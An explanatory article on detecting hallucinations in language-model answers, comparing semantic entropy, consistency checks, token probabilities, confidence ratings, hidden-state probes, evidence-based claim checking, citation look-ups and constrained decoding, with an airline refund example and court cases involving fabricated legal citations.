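Using a base-2 logarithm gives the result in bits. The full version computes P(c) from the token probabilities of the answers in the group, rescaled so that the probabilities of all the groups add up to 1. A simpler version, which performed about as well, uses the share of samples in each group as P(c), so it needs only the text.

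Suppose the airline's guardrail samples five answers about refunds. Three of them, in different words, tell the customer to apply before travel. One gives her 90 days after travel, and one gives her 60. The groups have probabilities of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, and the entropy is

0.6 × 0.74 + 0.2 × 2.32 + 0.2 × 2.32 = 1.37 bits

A guardrail with a threshold of 1 bit flags this question. Suppose instead that all five samples give her the same wrong answer, 90 days after travel. They form one group with a probability of 1, and because the logarithm of 1 is 0, the entropy is 0 bits. The guardrail passes the error, just as it would pass five matching correct answers.

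Semantic entropy scores the question, so right and wrong drafts for the same question get the same score. The assistant gets the earlier refund question wrong 27% of the time. If there is only one wrong answer, a guardrail that draws four more samples and flags any disagreement with the draft would stop 99.5% of the wrong drafts, but also 72% of the right ones. That may be acceptable if the fallback is a human agent, but it would be annoying if the fallback is "I don't know".

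### The original results

Farquhar and colleagues tested six open models from the LLaMA 2, Falcon and Mistral families on five sets of questions covering trivia, general knowledge, life sciences, real Google searches and school arithmetic. They withheld the passages that came with some of the questions because models given the passages made too few mistakes to study.

"Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy" scored detectors by AUROC, the probability that a detector gives a random wrong answer a higher score than a random right one. Random guessing gets 0.5 and a perfect detector gets 1. Semantic entropy, which measures how much a model's sampled answers vary in meaning, averaged 0.790 over the 30 combinations of model and question set. Entropy that ignored meaning averaged 0.691, asking the model whether its answer was true averaged 0.698, and a classifier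 trained on the model's internal states averaged 0.687. The classifier did even worse when it was trained on a different question set. Semantic entropy needs no such training, which was good evidence that it could cope with unfamiliar questions.

The method also raised false alarms. One model dated the launch of a British television service sometimes to 1998 and sometimes to 1 October 1998, and the grouping step treated these as different answers, although both were right.

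For longer texts, the researchers split GPT-4's biographies of 21 little-known people into 150 claims and, for each claim, wrote questions that it would answer. They then had GPT-4 answer each question three more times. Semantic entropy again identified false claims better than asking the model whether each claim was true.

### What newer models changed

The 2024 results come from models that are now several generations old. In *From Tokens to Semantics*, Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues (2026) ran semantic entropy on GPT-5.4 with seven question sets. Its AUROC was between 0.48 and 0.62, and on several sets it was no better than chance. The main reason was that the samples often agreed even when the answer was wrong. Across the models they tested, all the samples fell into one group for 39% to 99% of the wrongly answered questions, depending on the question set.

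Part of this may come from how they grouped the answers. They converted each answer into a list of numbers representing its meaning and grouped answers whose lists were similar enough, instead of testing for entailment. In one finance question, the wrong answer differed from the right one only in the year, 2021 instead of 2022. Two such answers could easily land in one group, while a test of mutual entailment would probably separate them. A variant that measures degrees of similarity without forming groups scored 0.75 on synthetic financial texts and 0.77 on handwritten cheques, where the standard version scored 0.49 and 0.50. So the samples did differ there, and the grouping had hidden it. On the other five sets, though, the variant reached only 0.54 to 0.67. Each set had only 30 to 200 questions, so small differences in ranking mean little.

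Training is another likely cause. *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* (2026) points out that models trained to follow instructions may give answers that vary little in meaning even when the models are uncertain. Raising the temperature doesn't reliably fix this. When Pawar and colleagues raised it from 0.5 to 1.2, the scores of detectors that combined semantic and token signals rose from 0.63 to 0.71 on one set of questions but fell from 0.70 to 0.46 on another.

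Disagreement between answers can also be legitimate. One question is how many jurors sit in a criminal trial, and 6, 7, 12 and 15 are all acceptable answers, depending on the jurisdiction.

Compute use has improved more clearly than accuracy. Generating ten samples takes about ten times as much compute as generating one, and grouping them takes between 18 and 90 entailment checks, depending on the number of groups. *When Does Delegation Beat Majority?* (2026) describes a substitute that needs less compute, the semantic entropy probe, which estimates the entropy from the model's internal state in a single pass, avoiding a five- to tenfold overhead. The probe is usually somewhat less accurate than sampling.

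### Two answers from four frontier models

A much simpler consistency check did well on more capable models. Kalai and colleagues had Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 answer each SimpleQA question twice, independently. Each model then judged whether its two answers were consistent. If they were, the system gave the first one, and otherwise it abstained.

The table shows each result without the check and then with it. A right answer scores one point, a wrong answer minus one, and an abstention zero. For the last column, the model's instructions also included the value of an abstention.

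| Model | Wrong answers | Right answers | Score, rule not stated | Score, rule stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 28% → 9% | 71% → 61% | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 44% → 14% | 49% → 42% | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 47% → 15% | 49% → 36% | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 30% → 20% | 37% → 34% | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

The check reduced wrong answers for every model, and between two thirds and four fifths of the answers it withheld were wrong. It also withheld some right answers, which lowers scores on benchmarks that reward guessing. When scoring deducted a point for each wrong answer, the check raised every score.

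Stating the rule helped even without the check, because the models then declined more of the doubtful questions themselves. That left fewer doubtful answers for the check to catch, and its gains were mostly smaller. With penalties of 3 and 9 points for a wrong answer, the check still improved the scores of all four models, which without it were below zero and so worse than if the models had answered "I don't know" every time.

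Three of the models repeated about a third of their errors consistently enough to pass the check, while Claude Opus 4.5 did so for two thirds of its errors. Opus often abstained even without any check, so it may have avoided many of the guesses that a second sample would have exposed.

These results look much better than those for semantic entropy on GPT-5.4. SimpleQA tests recall of obscure facts, so a model that lacks the fact has to guess and may well guess differently the next time. Several of the seven datasets that Pawar and colleagues used instead supply a document or an image to read. The methods for comparing answers also differed between the experiments, so it's hard to tell how much of the gap comes from the questions.

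### Token probabilities

Some suppliers return the probability of each token along with the text, which gives the guardrail an uncertainty signal without extra samples. A common score for a token with probability p is −log₂ p, which is higher for less likely tokens. In the refund example, "before" has a probability of 73% and scores 0.45 bits, while "within" has a probability of 27% and scores 1.89 bits.

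A detector can score a sentence by the average over its tokens or by the highest single value. The doubt can show up at a single word, because once "within" is in place, "90 days after travel" may follow with near certainty. Suppose the sentence has ten tokens and the model gave the other nine a probability of 99% each. The averages are then 0.20 bits for the wrong sentence and 0.06 for the right one, a difference that is easy to miss among sentences of varied wording. The highest values are 1.89 and 0.45. In the tests by Manakul and colleagues, the highest value was better than the average at finding false sentences, but slightly worse at finding accurate ones.

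Token probabilities reflect uncertainty about both facts and wording. For example, few of the 1,000 texts about Feynman that Thinking Machines Lab generated gave his birthplace as "New York City", although that is correct.

The probabilities also have to come from the model that wrote the text. Manakul and colleagues used LLaMA, an open model, to score GPT-3's text. With the highest value as the score, the correlation with human ratings dropped from 0.58 using GPT-3's own probabilities to −0.23 using LLaMA's, probably because the two models tend to write differently. Suppliers may also reveal very few probabilities. GPT-5.4 returned only the probability of the chosen token, which weakened the token-based detectors that Pawar and colleagues tested.

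### Stated confidence

A guardrail can also prompt the model to state its confidence, either as a percentage or as a phrase on a scale from "very low" to "very high". Another method, P(True), prompts the model to say whether its answer is true and measures the probability it assigns to the token "True".

Such numbers are easiest to use if they are calibrated, meaning that answers with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. Researchers often measure calibration by sorting answers into confidence bands and averaging the gap between confidence and accuracy across the bands. This average is called the expected calibration error.

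Assistants typically lose calibration in post-training, as GPT-4 did. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, compared the base (pretrained only) and instruction-trained versions of six open models on multiple-choice questions, using the probability of each option as the confidence. Instruction training raised accuracy by 3.7 percentage points on average and calibration error by 13.1 points. Putting the questions in chat format added another 2.7 points to the error. For the smallest Qwen3 model they tested, the error rose from 4 points to 24.

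Asking the models for their confidence didn't solve the problem. Each model had to give its confidence in all four options in turn, so a model that was confident in everything did badly. When asked for percentages, Llama 3.1 70B had a calibration error of 17 points before instruction training and 41 points after it, in chat format.

The models were also more confident in an answer when the conversation presented it as their own than when it presented the same answer as the user's. The difference averaged 16 points with P(True), 18 with percentages and 27 with verbal phrases. A guardrail can therefore present the assistant's draft as the user's before asking for a confidence rating. In the experiments, this cut the calibration error by 10 to 26 points on average, depending on the method, and required no retraining.

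### Why training after pretraining spoils calibration

*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) offers an explanation for why base models are calibrated, even in the meaning of whole answers. If the majority answer is right only 60% of the time on questions where 70% of a model's samples agree, the model could predict its training text better by slightly lowering the probability of every wording of those majority answers. Pretraining should find such an easy improvement.

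The model can make the adjustment only if it can predict, before it writes the first word, how likely each answer is. That is plausible for a one-word answer, but much less so when the model reasons at length before answering. The theory therefore predicts that base models will be well calibrated when they answer in a word or a sentence, but it offers no guarantee for models that reason step by step or have had further training. In tests on four datasets, using models with 0.5 to 70 billion parameters, only the base models with short answers were reliably calibrated, which fits the theory. The proof covers only part of the argument, and the rest is conjecture with experimental support.

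Training by reward can stop a model's probabilities from reflecting its uncertainty. Suppose the training data leave a 60% chance that one deadline is right and a 40% chance that another is. A model trained to predict text does best by giving the deadlines those probabilities, but a model trained with a point for each right answer does best by always choosing the first. After enough such training, all its samples agree, even though it is still wrong 40% of the time. Neither token probabilities nor semantic entropy would then show the uncertainty.

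A poorly calibrated signal can still be useful. If a model assigns 99% confidence to every right answer and 95% to every wrong one, it is badly overconfident, but a threshold of 97% separates the two perfectly. AUROC measures only how well confidence ranks right answers above wrong ones. The signal is no help when right and wrong answers have the same confidence, because no threshold can then separate them.

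### Probes on hidden states

As a model processes text, each layer represents every token as a list of numbers called a hidden state. A probe is a small classifier that reads these numbers. It may detect signs of a likely error that the model's output doesn't show.

Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, trained probes to find made-up names, dates and citations in long answers. With h_i for the hidden state at token i, their simplest probe computes

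p_i = σ(w · h_i + b)

Here w is a list of weights, b is a constant, and σ maps the result to a value between 0 and 1. Training adjusts only w and b, so the probe adds almost no computation and leaves the model's output unchanged.

Getting the labels is the hard part. The researchers had open models write long, detailed answers on subjects such as medicine, court cases and famous people. Claude 4 Sonnet then picked out each name, date or citation and searched the web to check whether it was supported. A person who checked 50 of these labels agreed with 84%. In a separate test with planted errors, the labelling process caught 81% of the errors and wrongly flagged 16% of the unchanged items.

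A phrase labelled as made-up may be wrong only in part, such as the last two digits of "born in 2002". The training therefore rewards the probe for giving a high score to at least one token in a made-up phrase and low scores to all the tokens in a true one. A stronger version also trains LoRA adapters, which are small additions to the model itself. These can alter what the model writes, so the training also penalizes changes to its output.

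The probe scores each token as the model produces it. If the airline's assistant starts to cite a regulation that doesn't exist, the guardrail can stop the sentence before the customer sees it. Sampling methods can't do this because they need complete answers.

On long answers from Llama 3.3 70B, the stronger probe had an AUROC of 0.90 and the simple probe 0.87. A version of semantic entropy adapted to long text scored 0.71. On medical questions held out of training, the stronger probe scored 0.91 and semantic entropy 0.60. The stronger probe also scored 0.88 on mathematics, where there are no names or citations to check, although it was trained on no mathematics problems.

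The comparison on long answers may somewhat overstate the probes' advantage. The same labelling process produced both the training and the test labels, so a probe can score higher by learning that process's mistakes, while semantic entropy can't. But the probes also did better on trivia and mathematics, where the test questions have known answers, so labelling mistakes are unlikely to explain the whole gap.

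Even the stronger probe caught only about 70% of the made-up items in long answers when its threshold allowed false alarms on 10% of the true ones. In an answer with 50 names and dates, 5 of them made up, the probe would catch three or four of the 5 and wrongly flag four or five of the other 45, so more than half of its flags would be wrong. In a test on SimpleQA, the system stopped and abstained whenever a token's score passed the threshold. This reduced fabrication meaningfully only when the system also gave up about half of its correct answers, which Obeso and colleagues considered impractical.

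The probes also target invented items more than wrong connections between real ones. For example, if the assistant wrongly claims that a real airline flies to a real airport, neither name is false. Like any detector trained on labelled errors, a probe also has to work on subjects it wasn't trained on.

### Confident and consistent errors

All these signals are weakest when a model is confidently wrong. If hundreds of old forum posts repeat a refund rule that an airline has since dropped, a model trained on them can give that rule every time, with high token probabilities and stated confidence. Farquhar and colleagues designed their method to detect arbitrary errors, which change from one sample to the next, and did not claim that it detects consistent errors like this one.

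Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, tested detectors separately on self-consistent errors and on errors that varied across samples. They called an error self-consistent if the model's top answer and 15 further samples all had the same wrong meaning. The table gives the range of AUROC scores across four open models and two sets of questions.

| Detector | Errors that varied | Self-consistent errors |
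|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.82–0.92 | 0.36–0.54 |
| Token probabilities | 0.65–0.86 | 0.46–0.63 |
| P(True) | 0.67–0.85 | 0.53–0.75 |
| Probes trained on similar questions | 0.86–0.96 | 0.75–0.86 |

The result for semantic entropy is nearly true by definition, since the researchers selected these errors for their lack of disagreement. The other rows are more informative because they show that errors that look certain in the model's outputs also tend to look more like correct answers in its probabilities and hidden states. Still, the probes kept some useful accuracy, so some trace of the error often remains inside the model.

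Larger models made far fewer errors that varied between samples, but about as many self-consistent errors, or slightly more. If that pattern holds as models grow, a larger share of their errors will be self-consistent, and a guardrail based on sampling will catch a smaller share. This would fit the weak results on GPT-5.4, although Tan and colleagues tested no model with more than 72 billion parameters.

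One response is to combine signals. Pawar and colleagues examined questions for which all the samples fell into one group, so semantic entropy could not separate right answers from wrong ones. On six of their seven question sets, token uncertainty was typically higher for the wrong answers. But depending on the set, between 21% and 56% of the wrong answers had less token uncertainty than the median right answer, so a token-based detector would miss many of them too.

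A guardrail can also reword the question and compare the answers. *Mapping from Meaning* (2025) tested the base and chat versions of Llama 2 on reworded questions and found that the chat version's answers depended more on the wording. Five samples from one wording can therefore agree even when a slightly different wording would have produced another answer. The airline's guardrail could ask "Can I get my money back after my trip?" as well as "What is the refund deadline?" If the model has learned an error thoroughly, it will repeat the error however the question is worded.

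In *When the Wrong Key Wins*, Tong, Bai and colleagues (2026) remove part of the question. One of their examples asks which of two musicians recorded for Warner Bros. Records but did not play with a group called the All-Stars. The answer is Rod Stewart, but the model picked Eric Clapton, whom the second condition rules out. They suggest this happened because the training text links Clapton more strongly to the label.

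One detector finds the keyword that most strongly pushes the model toward one of two candidate answers, removes it and has the model answer again. If the first answer was wrong, removing the misleading keyword often corrects it. If the first answer was right, the model's new answers more often vary between the two. The method reached an AUROC of 0.91 on questions about scientists for which the model had shown that it knew the relevant facts. However, it needs two candidate answers to compare, and it can't recover a fact the model never learned or learned wrongly.

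Tong and colleagues match each detector to a cause of error. Sampling the model repeatedly suits answers that change from one attempt to the next, and removing keywords from the prompt suits questions that distract the model from something it knows. When the model's knowledge is itself wrong, the guardrail needs information from outside the model. A second model may help, since different models often don't share consistent errors.

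Outside evidence can help more directly. When Manakul and colleagues compared GPT-3's passages with the opening paragraph of the real Wikipedia article instead of with more GPT-3 samples, the correlation with human ratings rose from 0.78 to 0.86. For refunds, the airline already has the evidence it needs in its policy page. Five identical answers of 90 days give an entropy of zero, but all five contradict that page.

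## Checking claims against evidence

To catch a wrong answer that the model gives every time, a guardrail has to compare the answer with something outside the model. The usual method splits the output into separate claims, finds evidence for each one, tests whether the evidence supports it, and combines the verdicts.

Suppose the airline's assistant drafts this reply: "You can claim a refund within 90 days after travel. We'll pay it to your original card, and I've filed your request." A language model splits the draft into single claims and replaces words like "it" with what they refer to, so that each claim makes sense alone. A search then finds the passage of the policy page closest to each claim, and a classifier compares the two.

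| Claim | Closest passage on the policy page | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Customers can claim a refund up to 90 days after travel | "Customers must request refunds before departure." | Contradicted |
| The airline pays refunds to the original card | "We pay refunds to the card used for the booking." | Supported |
| The assistant has filed this customer's request | None | The page is silent |

This time the classifier tests for entailment in only one direction, from the passage to the claim. If the claim must be true whenever the passage is true, the passage supports it. If the two can't both be true, the passage contradicts it. Otherwise the passage neither supports nor contradicts the claim.

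The verdicts can be combined by reporting the share of claims that the evidence supports, here one in three. This works for comparing models but is risky in a guardrail, because a reply with 19 correct claims and one wrong deadline would score 95%. A guardrail can instead stop the reply if any claim fails, but a false alarm then becomes more likely as the number of claims grows. *GauntletScore* (Hobbs and Hinson, 2026) tested two commercial checkers that each accepted about 89% of supported claims. If such a checker errs independently on each claim, a reply with ten correct claims has a 69% chance of at least one false alarm.

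The classifier learned from examples how one text relates to another, so it can flag a wrong deadline that nobody has seen before. If the airline changes its deadline, it only has to update the page.

The guardrail can check claims only against the evidence it has, so it would also have to search the booking system to find out that the assistant never filed the request. A "silent" verdict is still useful because it identifies unconfirmed claims.

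### Checks against a document at hand

In the simplest case, the model already has the document, such as a policy page or an article to summarize. Models still add things that the document doesn't support. Hobbs and Hinson cite a leaderboard run by the company Vectara, on which the newest models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI had fabrication rates of 6.5% to 19.2% in October 2026 when they summarized a text they were given.

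*MiniCheck* (2024) describes a small entailment classifier for this job, with 770 million parameters. It reads a document and a sentence and produces a score, and a score above 0.5 counts as support. Write M(D, c) = 1 if document D supports claim c, and 0 if it doesn't. With several documents D_1 to D_k, the verdict is

max over j of M(D_j, c)

so one supporting document is enough. The classifier matched GPT-4's accuracy at a 400th of the cost.

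The same paper introduced LLM-AggreFact, a benchmark of claims, mostly written by language models, that people labelled as supported or unsupported by a document. The benchmark scores checkers by balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of supported claims a checker accepts and the share of unsupported claims it catches, so a checker that accepts everything scores 50%.

The best checkers now score just under 80%. Hobbs and Hinson report 79.51% for their own company's system, which combines three models, and 79.45% for the best single model, a difference far smaller than the margin of error. These scores are averages over 11 sets of claims that vary widely in difficulty. The leading systems scored 83% to 89% on one set of long answers but only about 60% on answers to expert-written questions, not much better than guessing.

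*Jev-as-a-Judge for RAG Claim Verification* (Do Rosario and Atef, 2026) compares two models on 495 of the benchmark's claims. Jev is a cheap checker that returns a verdict and a probability but writes no text. GPT-6 Astra is a general-purpose model, run at two levels of reasoning effort.

| Checker | Balanced accuracy | Unsupported claims passed | Cost per 1,000 claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | 73.3% | 23.2% | $0.05 |
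| GPT-6 Astra, low effort | 73.8% | 14.1% | $8.93 |
| GPT-6 Astra, high effort | 74.1% | 13.1% | $10.70 |

The checkers are almost equally accurate, but Jev passed many more unsupported claims than Astra and wrongly rejected fewer supported ones. If the airline sends a million replies a day with three claims each, checking them all would cost about $140 a day with Jev and $27,000 with Astra at low effort. Whether Astra is worth the extra money depends on how much a wrong refund deadline costs the airline.

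Token-level detectors mark the individual words that the evidence doesn't support. *Token-Level Truth* describes HaluGate, a detector from the project behind vLLM, a program for running language models. In its example, a model uses a software tool to look up the Eiffel Tower. The tool correctly returns construction dates of 1887–1889 and a height of 330 meters, but the model writes that the tower dates from 1950 and is 500 meters tall.

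HaluGate runs three small models in turn. The first checks whether the question calls for facts, so that a poem, for example, doesn't trigger a warning about unsupported claims. If it does, a detector takes the tool's result, the question and the answer as input and scores each token of the answer for lack of support. HaluGate joins neighboring tokens that score above 0.8 into flagged phrases, in this example "1950" and "500 meters". An entailment classifier then compares each phrase with the evidence and removes the flag if the evidence supports the phrase.

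According to the project's own measurements, all this typically adds 76 milliseconds, and 162 in the slowest 1% of cases, to an answer that takes 5 to 30 seconds to write. Longer evidence takes longer to check, and the detector alone needs about 365 milliseconds for 16,000 tokens.

On its own, HaluGate's detector misses nearly half of all fabrications, and a third of its flags are wrong. The entailment classifier can remove wrong flags but can't recover errors the detector missed, so the whole system must miss at least as many. These figures are for marked stretches of text, so they aren't comparable with LLM-AggreFact scores. HaluGate also can't check an answer when no tool has returned evidence, so it labels the answer as unverified and lets it through.

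### Checks by search

When no source document is supplied, the guardrail has to find one. FActScore (2023) split biographies into small facts, looked for each one in Wikipedia and reported the share that Wikipedia supported. SAFE (Google DeepMind, 2024) used Google Search instead, with a language model writing the queries and judging the results. Both were designed to evaluate models, but a guardrail can follow the same steps.

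Even a short text can require many comparisons. *MiniCheck* reports that FActScore's biographies, which are 110 to 150 words long, each contain 26 to 41 facts, so checking every fact against five documents takes 130 to 205 comparisons. At the per-claim prices Do Rosario and Atef paid, this would cost about a cent per biography with Jev and $1.16 to $1.83 with Astra, plus the cost of the searches.

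In newer systems, one model can both search for evidence and judge the claim. Obeso and colleagues used this kind of check, with web search, to label training data for their probes. It was accurate enough for that purpose, but it wrongly flagged 16% of unchanged items, which is too many for a guardrail that blocks answers automatically.

In normal use, Hobbs and Hinson's system also searches the web and public records. They describe an AI-drafted outreach message that credited a lawyer with winning a court decision he had only written about. Nobody checked the message before sending it, and the system caught the error afterwards. Their score on the LLM-AggreFact benchmark doesn't measure how well the system searches, because the benchmark supplies the documents and they switched the search off.

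### Looking up names and numbers

Some claims contain a name or number that can be looked up in a register, such as a court case, flight number, fare code or software package. A guardrail can check these with an ordinary database query, which is fast, takes little compute and doesn't require a model to judge meaning. If the register is complete, this check catches every invented entry.

Court filings show how often people skip this check. The researcher Damien Charlotin keeps a database of court cases involving AI fabrications, mostly invented citations. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) put the total at 712 decisions at the end of 2025. Hobbs and Hinson report that it had reached 2,292 cases in more than 40 countries by November 2026.

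Charlotin generally includes a case only if the court found or implied that a party had relied on fabricated material, so the database leaves out fabrications that no court noticed. The number of cases worldwide fell in both the second and third quarters of 2026, according to *Scholar Warns AI Pitfalls Can Go Beyond Hallucinations* (Keckley, 2026), so a growing total doesn't mean that the problem is still accelerating.

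Legal Reader's *AI “Hallucinations” Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings* (2026) reports an analysis by the company LawDistrict of 3,609 such errors. In 53% of them, the cited case didn't exist, which a search for the case name would reveal. Another 20% were false quotations, and a text search of the opinion would catch those that appear nowhere in it. The remaining quarter or so were mostly wrong descriptions of real cases, which a person or program can find only by reading the opinion.

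The Irish Times' *Lawyer barred from European court over ‘numerous’ errors in submissions* (2026) describes a lawyer whose AI-drafted submissions to the European Court of Human Rights contained all three kinds of error. They cited cases that didn't exist, made-up paragraphs attributed to real judgments, and real judgments that plainly contradicted her argument. In November 2026 the court barred her from representing clients there for two years. It noted that even a "cursory" look at its database would have exposed many of the errors.

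Asking a model to fix its own citations does not replace looking them up. The Straits Times' *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) describes a Louisiana lawyer whose clerk found made-up quotations in a draft. The lawyer asked Claude to correct them and filed the result without reading it. The judge found seven quotations that were missing from the original decisions or misrepresented them.

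A name can also exist and still be wrong. When researchers asked the legal research tool Lexis+ AI for notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who is fictional, it cited a real case that another judge had decided. A look-up that compares the judge, court and year as well as the case name would catch this. An attacker can also publish a malicious software package under a name that models tend to invent. The name is then in the public register, so a company is safer checking against its own list of approved packages.

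### Legal tools that retrieve documents and still fabricate

Lexis+ AI and its competitors use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which the software searches a database for relevant documents and the model writes its answer from them. RAG is a way to prevent fabrication, but it doesn't check the finished answer. Vendors have still advertised it as if it made checking unnecessary, and LexisNexis promised "hallucination-free" linked citations.

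Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucination-Free?*, tested three of these tools and, for comparison, GPT-4 without retrieval. They wrote or collected just over 200 legal questions, including bar exam questions, questions about overturned cases and questions with a false premise. They registered the questions publicly before running them in spring 2024, so they couldn't pick the ones the tools failed on. They graded every answer by hand, counting it as a hallucination if it contained a false statement or cited a source that didn't support it. A fourth person regraded 48 answers without seeing the original grades and agreed with them on 85%.

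Lexis+ AI and Thomson Reuters's Ask Practical Law AI each hallucinated on a little over one question in six. Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research hallucinated on one in three, and GPT-4 on 43%, according to LLRX's *What the Science Says About Hallucinations in Legal Research* (2026). Retrieval helped, but much less than the advertising suggested. A low rate can also come from not answering. Ask Practical Law AI gave incomplete answers or none to 62% of the questions. Westlaw's answers were the longest, averaging 350 words, which gave it more chances for error.

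Many of the errors came with a citation to a real case. Westlaw cited the Supreme Court's decision in *Robers v. United States* for the opposite of what the court had held. In another answer, it presented a company's announcement, which the court had only described, as the court's own view. Magesh and colleagues consider such errors potentially more dangerous than an invented case because they are harder to spot. A database query would pass both citations. An entailment check against the opinion would have a fair chance of catching the errors, but a classifier could also confuse what a court describes with what it decides.

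The products have changed since 2024, so these rates shouldn't be read as current, but the problem remains. Vaquill (2026), a legal data company, describes an April 2026 US appeals court case in which a lawyer admitted using Westlaw's newer CoCounsel, and the court warned that the risk remains even with tools from trusted legal providers. A new court rule quoted in UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) requires filers to verify that their authorities "exist and are accurately cited". A look-up can confirm that an authority exists, but checking that it is accurately cited requires comparing the citing passage with the authority's text.

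### How the check goes wrong

Splitting a sentence into separate claims can remove the detail that makes a claim wrong. For example, an assistant might tell a customer that they have 21 days to ask for a refund, and the splitting step might reduce this to "the deadline is 21 days". If the policy page gives 21 days for reporting lost baggage, the guardrail passes the wrong answer. Rewriting each claim to name its subject usually prevents this. Another option is to check whole sentences. In the *MiniCheck* experiments, splitting sentences into facts was unnecessary because the classifier had been trained to check all the facts in a sentence at once.

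Splitting claims into parts before checking them seems to help with longer texts. Hobbs and Hinson tested a system that does this, and it scored 76% on multi-sentence summaries of news articles. Two of the models inside it scored 66% and 67% when they judged the same summaries whole. On sentences from Wikipedia, the system had no real advantage, and one of the two models beat it by four points. The system also differs from its component models in other ways, so splitting may explain only part of the gain on news summaries. Results like these depend on how a system divides the text, so Belikova and Rykov warn against comparing claim-level scores based on different ways of splitting.

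Retrieval can return the wrong passage. Search software mostly looks for similar text, but Magesh and colleagues point out that which legal rule applies also depends on the court and the date. The airline has the same problem if its business-class tickets are refundable after travel. The passage about them closely resembles the 90-day answer, so the guardrail may use it to approve that answer for a customer in economy. The obvious remedy is to filter passages by ticket type and date before the search. The system from Hobbs and Hinson accepts a contradiction only when two models agree. This protects against an error by one model but is less useful here, because two models given the same wrong passage will probably both be wrong.

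The source itself may be false or out of date. Lexis+ AI presented the abortion standard from *Planned Parenthood v. Casey* as current law, although the Supreme Court had overruled *Casey* in 2022. It linked to a real, valid case that described the standard, so an entailment check against that case would have passed the answer. Searching the open web increases the risk if the guardrail requires only one supporting document, because a false claim can then pass on the basis of a single bad page. A guardrail can give more weight to authoritative sources and count pages that copy one another as one source. Hobbs and Hinson do both in normal use, but not in their benchmark run, so their score doesn't show how much these measures help. For refunds, the airline's best protection is one current policy page that someone is responsible for updating.

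A claim can be true but missing from the source. If the assistant correctly tells a customer that Lisbon is an hour behind Madrid, the policy page won't support it. LLM-AggreFact's convention is to count such a claim as unsupported, which Do Rosario and Atef consider right for a guardrail of this kind. The convention is reasonable for claims about things like refund deadlines, though it is annoying to have a correct time zone flagged. A guardrail can address this by treating claims the source doesn't mention differently from claims it contradicts. HaluGate gives a contradiction twice the severity of a claim that the evidence neither supports nor contradicts, so a company can block contradictions and only add a warning to the other claims. MiniCheck's classifier labels both kinds "unsupported", so a guardrail built on it needs another model to tell them apart.

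Omissions are harder to catch because there is no claim to check. "Yes, you can get a refund" agrees with the policy page but leaves out that the customer must ask before departure. Lexis+ AI made a similar mistake when it described a Missouri law against camping on state land. It cited a case but didn't mention that the state's supreme court had struck down the law in that case. *Precision Is Not Faithfulness* (2026) examines this problem in scoring. A model can score well by stating very little if the metric considers only what it states, so the study also measures coverage, the share of relevant facts that the answer includes. Measuring coverage requires a complete list of those facts. The airline could write one for refunds, where every answer should mention the deadline, but it could hardly write one for every question a customer might ask.

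Sometimes a claim follows only from two passages combined. Suppose a policy page requires refund requests "before the first departure" and, further down, treats a return ticket as a single booking. Together, these rules mean that a customer who has flown out can't get a refund for the flight home. A checker that compares the claim with one passage at a time will find no support and raise a false alarm.

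MiniCheck addresses this weakness through its training data. For each fact in a claim, GPT-4 wrote two sentences that support the fact only together, then a document that contained both. Leaving out one of the sentences produced a nearly identical document that no longer supported the claim. A classifier trained on such pairs has to combine sentences to get the answers right. This works only if both sentences are in the text the classifier reads, so the guardrail may need to join several passages before checking the claim.

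A classifier that judges meaning in one step is poorly suited to longer chains of conditions, or to a deadline that depends on counting days across time zones. If someone translates the policy into formal logic, ordinary software can work out the consequences exactly.

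## Rules, formal checks and restricted outputs

A classifier that compares a claim with a passage can misread either one. A formal rule that ordinary software can apply always gives the same result for the same output, and it can specify exactly which outputs may pass. If the airline sells tickets under five fare codes, a rule that allows only those five blocks every invented code, including codes no tester has seen.

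A rule is exact only about the property it checks. For example, a rule that requires a genuine fare code also accepts one copied from another customer's ticket. Developers can apply rules while the model is writing, to the finished text, or to an action the model requests, and all three approaches have a similar gap.

### Constrained decoding

Much of what a language model writes goes to other software. When the airline's assistant looks up or changes a booking, it must send the booking system a record in JSON, a standard text format with named fields. A schema lists the fields and the type of value each can hold. Constrained decoding enforces the schema by removing every token that would break it before the model picks the next one.

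Willard and Louf (2023), in *Efficient Guided Generation for Large Language Models*, restrict a model's output with a finite automaton, a machine that moves between a fixed number of states as it reads characters. Their example generates a decimal number from a toy vocabulary of five tokens: "A", ".", "42", ".2" and "1". At the start, the automaton has no move for "A", so the software sets that token's probability to zero and samples from the other four. If it draws ".2", the number can't have another decimal point, so only "42" and "1" remain for the next draw.

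With p_i for the model's probability of token i, and m_i equal to 1 if the automaton accepts the token and 0 if it doesn't, the software samples from

q_i = m_i × p_i / Σ_j (m_j × p_j)

Testing the whole vocabulary at every step would be slow, so Willard and Louf work out in advance which tokens each state accepts. During generation the software only looks up the list for the current state.

A finite automaton can't track brackets nested to arbitrary depth. OpenAI's *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API* (2024) describes a version built on a context-free grammar, a richer kind of rule set that can. On OpenAI's test of complex schemas, a GPT-4o model trained to follow schemas did so 93% of the time without the grammar and 100% of the time with it. The output isn't guaranteed to match the schema if the model declines the request or reaches its length limit partway through a record.

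The grammar guarantees only the form of the output. Suppose a field asks how many days after travel a customer can claim a refund, and the assistant's probabilities for the next token are 45% for "90", 15% for "30" and 40% for words that begin "I'm not sure". The field takes only numbers, so the software removes the words, and the probability of "90" rises to 75%. The finished record is well-formed but false, because the airline gives no refunds after travel. Blocking an admission of doubt can therefore lead the assistant to fabricate an answer. A schema can avoid this by accepting "unknown" as a value.

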